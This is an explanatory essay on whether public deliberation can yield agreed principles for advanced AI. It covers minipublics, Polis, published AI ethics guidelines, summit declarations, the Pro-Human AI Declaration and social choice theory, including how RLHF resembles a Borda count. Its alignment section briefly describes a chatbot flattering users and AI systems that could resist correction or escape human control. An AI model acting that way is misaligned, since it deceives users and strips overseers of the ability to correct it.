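# Can Public Deliberation Reach Agreement on Principles for Advanced AI?

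## What is public deliberation about AI ethics, and what would count as agreement?

Public ethical deliberation is organised discussion in which members of the public weigh reasons and evidence about what is right before they give a judgement. Many people want to apply it to artificial intelligence. They usually propose that, before AI becomes very powerful, society should discuss and agree on the ethics that advanced AI must follow. They hope to produce a set of AI principles, which are general statements of how AI systems should behave or how people should build and use them.

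AI companies have made versions of this proposal themselves. In its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said it hoped society would "agree on extremely wide bounds of how AI can be used" and leave individual users a lot of discretion within them. The same year, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that the data for giving AI human values should come from "society as a whole", according to the magazine The New Atlantis.

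In August 2026 the political theorist Hélène Landemore set out a fuller plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, which called for a "global constitution for AI" that most people in the world would find acceptable. She wants to ask people what the technology should do for them, what it must never do, and who should govern it and by what principles. In the first of three tiers, AI chatbots, which already reach about a billion people each, would put these questions to the public and produce a draft within months. In the second, online discussions among real people would test and correct the draft. In the third, local and national citizens' assemblies would feed into a global assembly, which could replace the draft. A month later Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argued for a global assembly on how fast AI development should go.

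How hard it is to reach agreement depends a good deal on how much the agreement has to cover. OpenAI wanted only outer limits, and Landemore wanted a minimal statement that would also show where regions differ, so neither asks humanity to settle all of ethics.

### How deliberation differs from a poll, a vote or expert advice

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that has catalogued hundreds of public deliberations, defines deliberation as weighing evidence and a wide range of perspectives in pursuit of common ground. It distinguishes this from debate, in which people try to win, and from bargaining, in which they trade concessions. It also separates deliberation from dialogue, which aims at mutual understanding without a decision, and from "opinion giving", in which people state a view without first having to learn anything or listen to anyone.

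An opinion poll belongs in that last category. In March 2026 the campaign behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) published a poll of 1,004 likely US voters, 80% of whom chose "humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits" while 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. But the favoured option combines human control with regulation, and the result doesn't show what respondents would give up for either.

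A vote gives everyone an equal say and produces a decision, but the voters often know little about the question. Claudia Chwalisz, in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, explains this trade-off with a trilemma from the political scientist James Fishkin: political equality, mass participation and real deliberation are all valuable, but pursuing any two undermines the third. A referendum gives up deliberation, and a weekend meeting of a small random sample gives up mass participation.

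Expert consultation involves plenty of learning but does not include the public. One reason to look beyond experts is that they disagree too. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that reasonable people, and rival moral theories, differ over which reasons matter and how much. Nobody can therefore prove that the chosen rules are correct, so supporters of public deliberation hope to justify them by giving everyone affected a fair say. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that either the public or experts would be enough alone, and lean towards combining the two.

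Chwalisz finds that deliberation works well for value dilemmas, complex trade-offs and long-term problems that elections encourage politicians to neglect, but is a poor fit for urgent decisions, national security and yes-or-no questions. Advanced AI is an awkward subject for deliberation because it has features from both lists. Landemore's fast first tier is meant to accommodate the urgency.

### Three ways of doing it

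Most serious exercises use a minipublic, a group of ordinary people chosen to resemble the population. Its members learn about an issue and discuss it. Organisers usually recruit them by civic lottery, sending invitations to a large random set of people and then drawing a balanced group from those who volunteer.

The deliberative poll, which Fishkin devised in 1988, is a minipublic built around a questionnaire. As Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes it, a random sample first answers the questionnaire. Members then receive balanced briefing materials and meet for a weekend to talk in small groups with trained moderators and question competing experts. At the end they answer the same questions again. The poll measures how their opinions changed and does not require them to sign a joint statement. Organisers often compare the results with those of a control group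 that did not take part.

Members of a citizens' assembly write joint recommendations after hearing evidence and discussing the options over several sessions. Ieva Česnulaitytė, in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, found that assemblies up to 2020 averaged 90 people and almost 19 days of meetings, against 226 people and under two days for a deliberative poll. Assemblies usually adopt their recommendations by majority vote, and often publish a minority report for members who were outvoted. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 considered abortion, among other subjects, and its recommendations led the government to call a referendum. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, count more than 1,000 assemblies, juries and similar forums worldwide, and concede that they are slow, expensive and hard to scale.

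Online platforms can include many more people. On Polis, the best known, participants see one statement at a time, each at most 140 characters long, and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements but cannot reply to anyone else's. The software groups people who vote similarly and reports where the groups agree and differ. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) studied 119 Polis conversations with nearly seven million votes and found that the results depend on more than the participants' opinions. The software can report only two to five groups, however many there really are. The organiser writes the opening statements and decides which new ones to admit. Participants had access to fewer than half of the statements in the final set.

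This method is closer to opinion giving than to deliberation under the OECD's definition, because participants don't have to read anything or respond to anyone before voting. Projects on AI principles have still used it, including one by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

### Five levels of agreement

When people are reported to have agreed on a principle in an exercise like these, they may have agreed on its wording, on what the words mean, on which principle takes priority in a conflict, on concrete cases, or on a fair procedure for settling the rest. People can agree on one of these and disagree on another, as they might with the sentence "humans should stay in control of AI."

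Agreement on wording is the easiest kind to get. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* contains the sentence "Humanity must remain in control", and its more than 900 signatories include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. But signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles, so each of them may still dislike a particular sentence. Agreement of this kind can also shrink once people start talking. In a British deliberative poll in 2010, the share of participants who wanted full disclosure of contacts between lobbyists and politicians or officials fell from 89% before the poll to 59% afterwards.

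"Humans" and "control" can each mean several things. The humans could be humanity as a whole, an elected government, the company that runs the system, or whoever is typing. Control could mean approving every action, being able to override the system, or merely having an off-switch. The declaration has separate clauses for these things, and a system can satisfy some and fail others. For example, a city might hand its welfare decisions to an AI system that nobody on its staff understands. The city chose to delegate, as one clause allows, and it can shut the system down, as another requires. But it lacks the "capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override" that a further clause calls for. Signatories could therefore disagree about whether the city has kept or lost human control, and each side could quote the declaration.

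Suppose the two of them settle on the demanding meaning: people must be able to understand and override the system. They still have to decide what happens when this conflicts with something else they value. An AI system that manages a power grid may need to react to a fault before any person could look at it. Making it wait for approval would keep the override real, at the price of blackouts. Liberty raises a similar problem. The declaration forbids AI from curtailing individual liberty, but keeping every powerful system under control might require inspections of privately owned computers. Steingrüber and Baum divide the work of choosing rules into identifying the relevant reasons, measuring their strength and combining them into a verdict. A list of principles gets through the first step. (Whether any method can fairly combine many people's rankings is a question for social choice theory,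 the mathematical study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective one.)

People who rank principles the same way can still disagree about a particular case. Suppose two people both rank human control above speed, except in emergencies. An AI company lets its models write and test most of the code for its next model, while engineers read summaries of the work and can halt it at any time. One person thinks the engineers are clearly in control. The other replies that people who read only summaries written by a model cannot know when to halt the work. Part of their disagreement is about how reliable the summaries are, a factual question that further discussion of principles will not resolve. People with quite different principles may also agree about a case, for example that a particular system should be switched off.

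People who cannot agree on the case might still agree on a procedure, such as accepting a ruling from a regulator, a court, a referendum or an assembly. The OECD's standard of "rough consensus" is a modest version of this. It requires a proposal that a large proportion of members "can at least live with", with a vote as the fallback. But people can dispute procedures too. The declaration would prohibit superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". It sets no threshold for either condition and names nobody to certify that they have been met. Someone who takes human control seriously might also object to Landemore's first tier, in which AI models would draft the rules for AI. Landemore accepts that such models are not neutral and that a few companies would control them.

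Different exercises test different levels of agreement. A Polis vote or an opinion poll records whether people agree with a statement. A deliberative poll records this after participants have heard what the statement might involve. An assembly has to settle at least some meanings and priorities to write its recommendations, so agreement there tends to be worth more, though fewer people take part.

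### Alignment, control and existential risk

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals and follow the principles that people intend. A chatbot that flatters its users when its developers wanted honest answers is misaligned in a small way. Misalignment becomes more serious as systems become more capable. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field" and argued that its designers must give it human-friendly motivations because it might become too powerful to stop.

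The control problem is how to keep AI systems under human direction when they are more capable than people. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, warned that AI with superhuman abilities could arrive within a few years, with no guarantee that people could control it. The control problem is narrower than "human oversight" in everyday discussion. For example, a rule that a doctor must approve an AI system's diagnosis concerns a tool whose work the doctor can check. The control problem becomes acute when nobody can check the work, or when the system can resist correction.

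An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) believes there is about a 50% chance that the development of smarter-than-human AI kills everyone. The danger is greatest when a system is misaligned and people can't control it, because people could correct a misaligned system they still controlled, and would have less need to control one that was reliably aligned.

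Choosing principles for an AI and making the AI follow them are separate tasks. Steingrüber and Baum call them the normative problem and the technical problem, and complain that people often confuse the two. Their examples are two common training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. In constitutional AI, developers train the model on a written list of principles. Both methods put principles into a system but don't determine where the principles come from, so a developer could take them from a philosopher or from a citizens' assembly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, makes a similar division, with separate headings for defining a system's purpose, building the system, and assessing whether it works as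 specified.

Human control of an AI system involves deciding who may override it and when, then building the system to accept those overrides, including in situations its developers never tested. Succeeding at one task doesn't ensure success at the other, because a system could reliably follow a bad principle or fail to follow a good one.

### Two objections

Critics attack the proposal at both points.

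People disagree deeply about right and wrong, and discussion may leave them as divided as before. To align AI with human desires, people would first have to align those desires with one another, which The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King* calls "no easy task".

The other objection is that agreement on principles would not help, because nobody yet has a way to make a superintelligence follow them. *Aligned to whom?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody can yet get any particular goals into an AI, so the question of whose values to choose is "moot".

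## Have experts, governments and campaigners already agreed on AI principles?

Companies, governments and campaign groups have published hundreds of lists of AI principles, most of them since 2016. The lists are similar and usually include fairness, transparency, accountability and respect for privacy. But they agree mostly on wording, so the public still has matters of substance to deliberate about. Members of the public contributed to very few of the lists.

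### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, held a conference at Asilomar in California to find out whether leading AI researchers and companies shared a vision for the technology. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers produced a list of principles. They collected a wide range of views from published reports and condensed them into a draft. They surveyed the attendees, revised the draft heavily, and gave it to small groups at the conference, which sometimes proposed several competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed everyone on every version. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants.

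This was closer to deliberation than most later efforts, because people discussed the wording and could change it. But a 90% threshold removes contested principles, so the final list can't show how much the group disagreed. The list also leaves the hardest question open. The tenth principle calls for highly autonomous systems to align with "human values", but the second, as reproduced in the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Asilomar AI Principles*, includes "What set of values should AI be aligned with" among the questions that still need research.

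Some supporters also interpreted the same principle in opposite ways. One of the 23 reads, in part, "There being no consensus, we should avoid strong assumptions" about the upper limits of AI. The computer scientist Dan Weld told the Future of Life Institute that he agreed, as any scientist would, but that the principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming soon. He worried much more about job losses and terrorism than about superhuman AI. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, took the principle to mean that people should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that.

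### What the guidelines have in common

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI. Five principles appeared in more than half of them: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, though the most common, transparency, appeared in 73.

Under these headings, the documents differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, what or whom it applied to, and how to put it into practice. On transparency, some authors wanted developers to disclose source code, while others wanted them to disclose how a system uses data, its limitations, or who is responsible for it. Data protection offices and non-profits tended to recommend audits, while companies tended to recommend technical fixes. Authors disagreed about whether an AI system could be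 held accountable or only people could. They also disagreed about whether AI should benefit customers, everyone, or "all sentient creatures".

Some of the convergence comes from how researchers group principles. Jobin and colleagues put non-discrimination, equality, diversity, access to technology and the right to challenge a decision under the heading of justice and fairness. This is a reasonable way to organise 84 documents, but it makes a company that promises to remove bias from its data appear to agree with a charity that wants a right of appeal.

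Some principles also conflict in practice. For example, developers may need larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, but people who want control over their personal data may not want to share it. Jobin and colleagues found no clear answer in the guidelines about which principle should take priority, and called for "deliberative mechanisms" to settle disagreements between regions of the world.

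Later reviews found much the same pattern. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) summarises two of them, by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues and by Thilo Hagendorff. The table shows the share of documents in each review that included each of four common principles.

| Principle | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Fjeld and colleagues (36) | Hagendorff (22) |
|---|---|---|---|
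| Transparency | 87% | 94% | 68% |
| Justice and fairness | 81% | 100% | 77% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 97% | 77% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% | 77% |

The disagreements about meaning also persisted. Fjeld and colleagues compared documents from two governments that could both say they valued privacy. A Chinese white paper from 2018 envisaged using AI to gather more information than people had consented to give, while an Indian discussion paper called for citizens to know enough to give effective consent.

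Corrêa and colleagues examined 200 documents from 37 countries and found 17 recurring principles. Their larger sample answers one complaint about the 2019 review, which had no documents from individual African or South American countries and took about 40% of its sample from the United States and Britain. But they started with principles from the earlier reviews and refined that list, so they were likely to find many of the same ones. The documents also aren't independent of each other. As *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) notes, the G20 group of large economies drew its AI principles from the OECD's. When one organisation copies another, a reviewer counts two documents in agreement, although only one group has thought the question through.

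There are also signs of agreement on practice. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025), a review of nine earlier reviews, found growing support for ethics boards, audits of algorithms and better documentation, but called for more research on whether these measures work.

In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) conclude that governments' commitment to ethical AI is broad but, in many national strategies, shallow. Of the 74 strategies they read, 68 included the ethical use of AI among their principles. Only 23 had human rights among their goals, and fewer than 35 included respect for human dignity. By comparison, 59 aimed to make the country a leader in AI.

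### Agreement between states

The widest agreement between governments on AI principles is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. The United States had left UNESCO and was not among them. According to *The generative AI ethics landscape as seen by Chinese middle school students*, the Recommendation has ten principles, including "proportionality and do no harm", fairness and non-discrimination, and safety and security. It is not a treaty, and states face no penalty for ignoring it.

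Since 2023 governments have also met at AI summits, first at Bletchley Park in Britain and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration warning that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. China did not join the ministers' statement in Seoul in 2024.

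The agreement weakened further in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. It would have been hard to redraft the statement to satisfy both governments, because Britain wanted a more definite text and the United States was wary of its whole direction.

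A year later both of them endorsed the New Delhi declaration. NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) reported that China, Russia, Israel and Saudi Arabia did too, so the supporters included governments at war or close to it. The number of supporters grew from 86 countries on the day of publication to 89 countries and the EU a few days later, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

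However, they agreed to do very little. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found only voluntary initiatives in the declaration and no concrete commitments. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a decisive shift from the hazards of AI to spreading its benefits. The declaration also stresses national sovereignty, which leaves each government free to decide what "secure" and "trustworthy" mean at home. The rising totals don't by themselves show that governments will sign any text that requires little of them, since Britain invited far fewer countries to Bletchley than India invited to New Delhi. But the two governments that turned down the Paris text did accept this declaration, which required nothing of them.

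### How opponents came to share the Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 is harder to dismiss as empty. Its 33 principles fall into five groups: human control, concentration of power, human experience, liberty, and corporate accountability. Although some are as broad as any of the Asilomar principles, others are specific enough for a company to break. The declaration would require developers to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thinking. It would also deny AI systems legal personhood and impose criminal penalties on executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children.

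The endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, recruited participants personally and that there was a trial meeting in Manhattan. The text was developed in several workshops, according to Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, and about 90 people then met in a New Orleans hotel in January to ratify it. None of them knew who else was coming. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's show, was surprised by how quickly they agreed that, for example, companies shouldn't profit from children's emotional attachment to AI. At least 94% of those present approved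 each principle.

This is evidence that people with very different politics and religious beliefs can agree on more than platitudes about AI. It is weaker evidence about society as a whole, because the organisers chose who came and deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Nguyen that corporate interests tend to take over such meetings. That may well be true, but excluding executives also makes it much easier to agree on criminal penalties for them.

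The participants also had a common opponent. Randi Weingarten, who leads the teachers' federation and helped draft the text, described the result as a "key demanding coalition", meaning an alliance of political opponents who want the same thing from lawmakers. Such a coalition can hold together even if its members care about different parts of the text. A church might sign mainly for the clause on family and faith, a union for the one on shared prosperity, and an AI safety group for the ban on superintelligence. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the text but noted that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work. The organisers list staff of the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative Heritage Foundation as participants in New Orleans, but they list neither organisation as an endorser.

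The declaration also repeats some of the Asilomar wording: "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems." Sam Altman and Elon Musk were among those who backed the Asilomar principles in 2017. In 2026 a petition for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* accused both men of racing to conquer AI "at all costs". Opposing sides in the dispute about how to build AI have therefore endorsed the same sentence about human control, which suggests that it does little to settle their dispute.

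### Do the lists agree only because they are vague?

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made this criticism in 2019, when most of the lists were new. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the "principles problem", meaning that the guidelines had converged on principles but not on how to put any of them into practice. Mittelstadt compared AI with medicine, where general principles do guide practice. Doctors share a basic aim, the health of the patient, and they have long-established professional norms, tested ways of applying the principles, and legal accountability when they fail. AI developers had much less of this, so he thought similar principles would guide their work less effectively.

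John P. Nelson (2026), in *What Do We Want From AI?*, argues that people can agree about AI ethics "only on the tamest of terms". Everyone supports fairness in the abstract, he points out, but Americans have argued for decades about whether affirmative action is fair. Liberty and equality are both human values, and pursuing one can come at the expense of the other. His example of a tame agreement is the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk of 2023, about which he asks who could disagree. (Weld's discomfort at Asilomar suggests that some people could.)

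Nelson would instead start with what the policy scholar Barry Bozeman calls public values, which are goals that almost everyone in a political community already endorses, such as those written into its constitution and major laws. When Bozeman surveyed more than 2,000 US citizens, over 90% supported values including freedom of speech, freedom of religion, gender equality and physical safety. Over 80% supported privacy and access to health care. Nelson argues that opinions about a new technology can change quickly as people learn about it, while the values behind them tend to stay the same. He therefore wants policymakers to list such values and check how AI affects each one. He also wants citizens to deliberate about what the values imply for AI, and states to experiment with different rules.

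This doesn't get rid of vagueness. Nelson's list includes civil liberties and national security, which conflict at least as often as liberty and equality, and he accepts that people disagree about what public values mean in particular cases. An advantage of his approach is that a country has usually argued about its public values for a long time. American courts have spent generations deciding what freedom of speech covers, but there is no comparable body of rulings on "human-centred AI". The approach works less well between countries because the values belong to a particular political community, so the governments at New Delhi could not use an American list to work out what they have in common.

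Defenders of the lists can reply that vague principles are useful even if they settle nothing by themselves, because legislators can make them precise later. Nelson gives some support for this, noting that the US Food and Drug Administration grew out of a few widely held ideas about public safety.

Transparency, the most common principle in the 2019 review, is one test of whether experts, governments and campaigners agree. The review included ethics guidelines written by an expert group that the European Commission had appointed. Under transparency, the guidelines listed a right to know when one is dealing with an AI system. The EU later made this law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system and that synthetic content be marked. The Pro-Human AI Declaration contains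 a similar demand for labels.

So the reply is partly right, because a vague principle did help to produce a definite legal duty. But the principle was too vague to determine which duty legislators should create. Under the same heading, the guidelines also called for source code, explanations of decisions and information about investments, and Article 50 covers only a small part of this. That part is also fairly easy to define, cheap to comply with and hard to object to. "Humanity must remain in control" would be much harder to turn into a legal duty, because "humanity" and "control" can mean so many things.

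### How much of this involved the public?

Ordinary people mostly had no part in writing these texts. The Asilomar attendees were invited AI experts. Companies and government agencies were the two largest sources of the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues collected, and diplomats negotiated the summit declarations. UNESCO did more to include the public. After 24 experts wrote its first draft, it invited anyone to comment on the draft online in 2020, though this was consultation rather than deliberation.

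The clearest exception is the Montréal Declaration of 2018, one of the 84 documents in the 2019 review. The Université de Montréal began with seven values and held workshops in which several hundred citizens, experts and other interested people discussed them. The final version had ten principles, including new ones on prudence and sustainable development.

The organisers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration did not run their opinion poll until February 2026, after the coalition had met to ratify the text. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports 69% to 85% support for individual principles. The ban on superintelligence had the least support, at 69%, but only 9% opposed it and more than a fifth neither agreed nor disagreed. Majorities of both Trump and Harris voters preferred the declaration's general approach over fast, lightly regulated development. The results are encouraging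 for the coalition, but the respondents could not change the text.

Governments do not seem in a hurry to change this. Fewer than 30 of the 74 national strategies that Faveri and Bhasin studied encouraged public consultation.

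## Can people who disagree about morality agree on principles in theory?

If governments did consult the public, they would have to turn many conflicting opinions into one set of principles. In theory, people with different moral beliefs can agree on some principles for AI without settling their moral disagreements. But no method of combining their opinions is fair in every way they might want, and sometimes there is no majority view. Pessimists usually start from these mathematical results. The economist Kenneth Arrow published the best known of them in 1951.

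### Arrow's theorem and the voting cycle

Arrow asked which methods could turn many people's rankings of some options into a single ranking for the group. He wanted a method to meet five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out formally. In plain words:

- The method works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a coherent ranking, perhaps with ties. If the group prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C.
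- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail whatever everyone else wants.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Each condition looks modest. Arrow proved that with three or more options no method can meet all five.

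Majority voting can fail to produce a coherent ranking, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. Suppose the public must decide how an AI model should respond to risky requests, such as detailed questions about poisons. The model could refuse (R), comply (C), or answer with a warning and leave out the most dangerous details (W). Three groups of equal size rank these options differently.

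| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Refuse | Warn | Comply |
| Moderate | Warn | Comply | Refuse |
| Permissive | Comply | Refuse | Warn |

The permissive group could have a good reason for its ranking, odd as it may look. Its members think adults should get full answers, and that an AI that withholds something should say so plainly instead of giving a lecture and half an answer.

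Refusing beats warning by two to one because the cautious and permissive groups both prefer it. Warning beats complying by the same margin, with the support of the cautious and moderate groups, and complying beats refusing by the same margin, with the support of the moderate and permissive groups. Whichever option the developer picks, two-thirds of the public would prefer the same alternative.

A cycle like this also gives power to whoever decides the order of the votes. If people first choose between refusing and warning, refusing wins and then loses to complying. If they start with warning and complying, warning wins and then loses to refusing. If they start with refusing and complying, complying wins and then loses to warning. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that such results make "the will of the people" an incoherent idea. If he was right, it makes little sense to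 ask an AI company to follow the values of society as a whole.

### The discursive dilemma

Majorities can also contradict themselves when people vote on statements rather than options. Suppose three equal groups consider whether AI could escape human control, whether development should slow if that is possible, and whether development should in fact slow.

| Group | AI could escape control | If so, development should slow | Development should slow |
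|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Competitive | Yes | No | No |
| Sceptical | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group's views are consistent. The competitive group accepts the danger but thinks that slowing down would only help less careful rivals. The sceptical group would slow down if it believed in the danger, and sees no other reason to. Yet two-thirds of people accept the danger, two-thirds agree that the danger would justify slowing down, and two-thirds oppose slowing down.

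The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem, the discursive dilemma, extends beyond majority voting. No method can always give the group a complete and consistent set of opinions if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each person, treats all people equally, and settles every statement in the same way, by looking only at people's opinions on that statement.

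This matters for platforms such as Polis, where a list of the most popular statements could be inconsistent even if no participant's views were. Organisers can avoid this by asking only about the premises and drawing the conclusion themselves, or by asking only about the conclusion. In the example, asking about the premises leads to a slowdown and asking about the conclusion doesn't. Both procedures are defensible, so organisers should choose one before they know how people will vote.

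### Can discussion remove the cycle?

Arrow's first condition requires a method to work for any set of rankings. Supporters of deliberation reply that talking a question through limits the rankings people will hold. Suppose the three groups discuss risky requests and come to place the options on one scale of caution, with refusing at one end, complying at the other and warning in between. The permissive group still ranks complying first, but now ranks warning second because it is closer to complying than refusing is. Its ranking changes from C>R>W to C>W>R. Warning now beats refusing, with the support of the moderate and permissive groups, and still beats complying, with the support of the cautious and moderate groups. This removes the cycle, although the groups still have three different first choices.

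Rankings like these are single-peaked. Each person has a favourite point on a shared scale and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, majority voting always yields a coherent ranking, and the winner is the favourite of the voter in the middle. The original rankings could not fit any scale, because the middle of three options on a scale can't be anybody's last choice, and in the cycle each option is the last choice of one group.

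In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues tested whether real discussions have this effect. They used nine deliberative polls, covering 13 issues, in which participants had ranked at least three options. One of the researchers, Fishkin, invented deliberative polling. For each issue, they found the scale that fitted the most participants' rankings and compared the share it fitted before and after the discussion.

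On average the share rose by 10 percentage points. It rose most, from 52% to 80%, on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share their tax revenue. Few people had thought about this issue, and it has a natural scale from full local control to compulsory sharing. An experiment within the New Haven poll suggests that discussion caused the rise. Half the participants discussed tax sharing first and half discussed the local airport first, and in each group the rise came largely or entirely while people were discussing tax sharing.

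The share did not rise overall on the three issues the public already knew well: the airport, the British monarchy, and whether Australia should become a republic. It rose by 8 points among participants who did well on factual questions at the end, but fell by 11 points among the rest. AI principles probably include both familiar and unfamiliar issues. Many people have an opinion about whether AI is dangerous, but few have considered when a chatbot should give a partial answer.

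Participants did not generally come to agree on what to do. They became more likely to share a first choice on only four of the 13 issues. In one Texas poll on electricity policy, the chance that two randomly chosen participants had the same first choice fell from 54% to 28%, while the share of participants who fitted a common scale rose from 37% to 50%. As List and colleagues put it, people came to "agree about what they are disagreeing about". This is enough to make cycles less likely, but anyone who wants a set of principles that nearly everyone supports will need more. (Whether discussion narrows disagreement about AI in particular is a question for experiments.)

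The results were also weak for the issues that most resemble a list of AI principles. In two of the Texas polls, participants ranked five broad goals, such as low cost, environmental quality and a reliable supply. Even after deliberation, the best scale fitted only 36% of participants in one poll and 33% in the other. Five options are harder to fit on a scale than three, but the goals also have no obvious order, and the same is true of AI principles such as safety, liberty, privacy and fairness.

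Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, object that sharing a scale already requires a lot of agreement. For discussion to produce a shared scale in the way supporters of meta-agreement describe, people have to use the same words with the same meanings and accept the same facts about where each option belongs. But much of politics is a struggle over what words such as "equality" mean. They also worry that people whose rankings don't fit the scale will seem irrational. This worry is fair, because the permissive group in the example objected to half-answers that an AI presents as help, and a scale of caution can't represent that objection. There is no problem if the discussion persuades its members to change their ranking, but if they change it because everyone else was talking about caution, the group has avoided a cycle by neglecting an objection it should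 have considered.

Rafiee Rad and Roy, in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, also argue, partly from computer simulations, that the usual account of how discussion prevents cycles needs qualifying. Participants in a deliberative poll also cannot invent a better option, such as giving full answers only to verified toxicologists. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, criticizes these polls for surveying what citizens think without letting them build proposals together, which he considers much harder and more valuable.

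### What the theorems rule out for AI

If a cycle remains after discussion, somebody has to choose a rule for breaking it, and that choice can decide the result. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank the options A, B, C; four rank A, C, B; nine rank B, C, A; four rank C, A, B; and two rank C, B, A. Three well-known voting methods produce three different winners from these ballots.

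| Method | How it works here | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Each option gets two points for a first place and one for a second | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | The option with the fewest first places drops out, and its voters' next choices count instead | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Majorities decide each pair, and the narrowest majority in the cycle does not count | B, C, A |

None of these methods has a dictator, and all of them treat voters equally, but they give up independence. Conitzer and colleagues regard this as the general lesson of the research that followed Arrow. In the risky requests example, with one voter from each group, a Borda count gives refusing, warning and complying three points each. If the permissive voter switches from C>R>W to C>W>R, warning has four points, complying three and refusing two. Complying is now ahead of refusing, although nobody has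 changed their mind about those two options. This is a little strange, but most people would probably prefer it to a dictator.

AI developers already use a rule of this kind, often without having chosen it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a scoring model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, under ideal conditions, the standard version of this training ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. It therefore favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, which critics of the Borda count say rewards blandness. Real scoring models are less flexible than the ideal ones, and can rank one answer below another even when every rater preferred the first, a mistake that no sensible voting rule makes.

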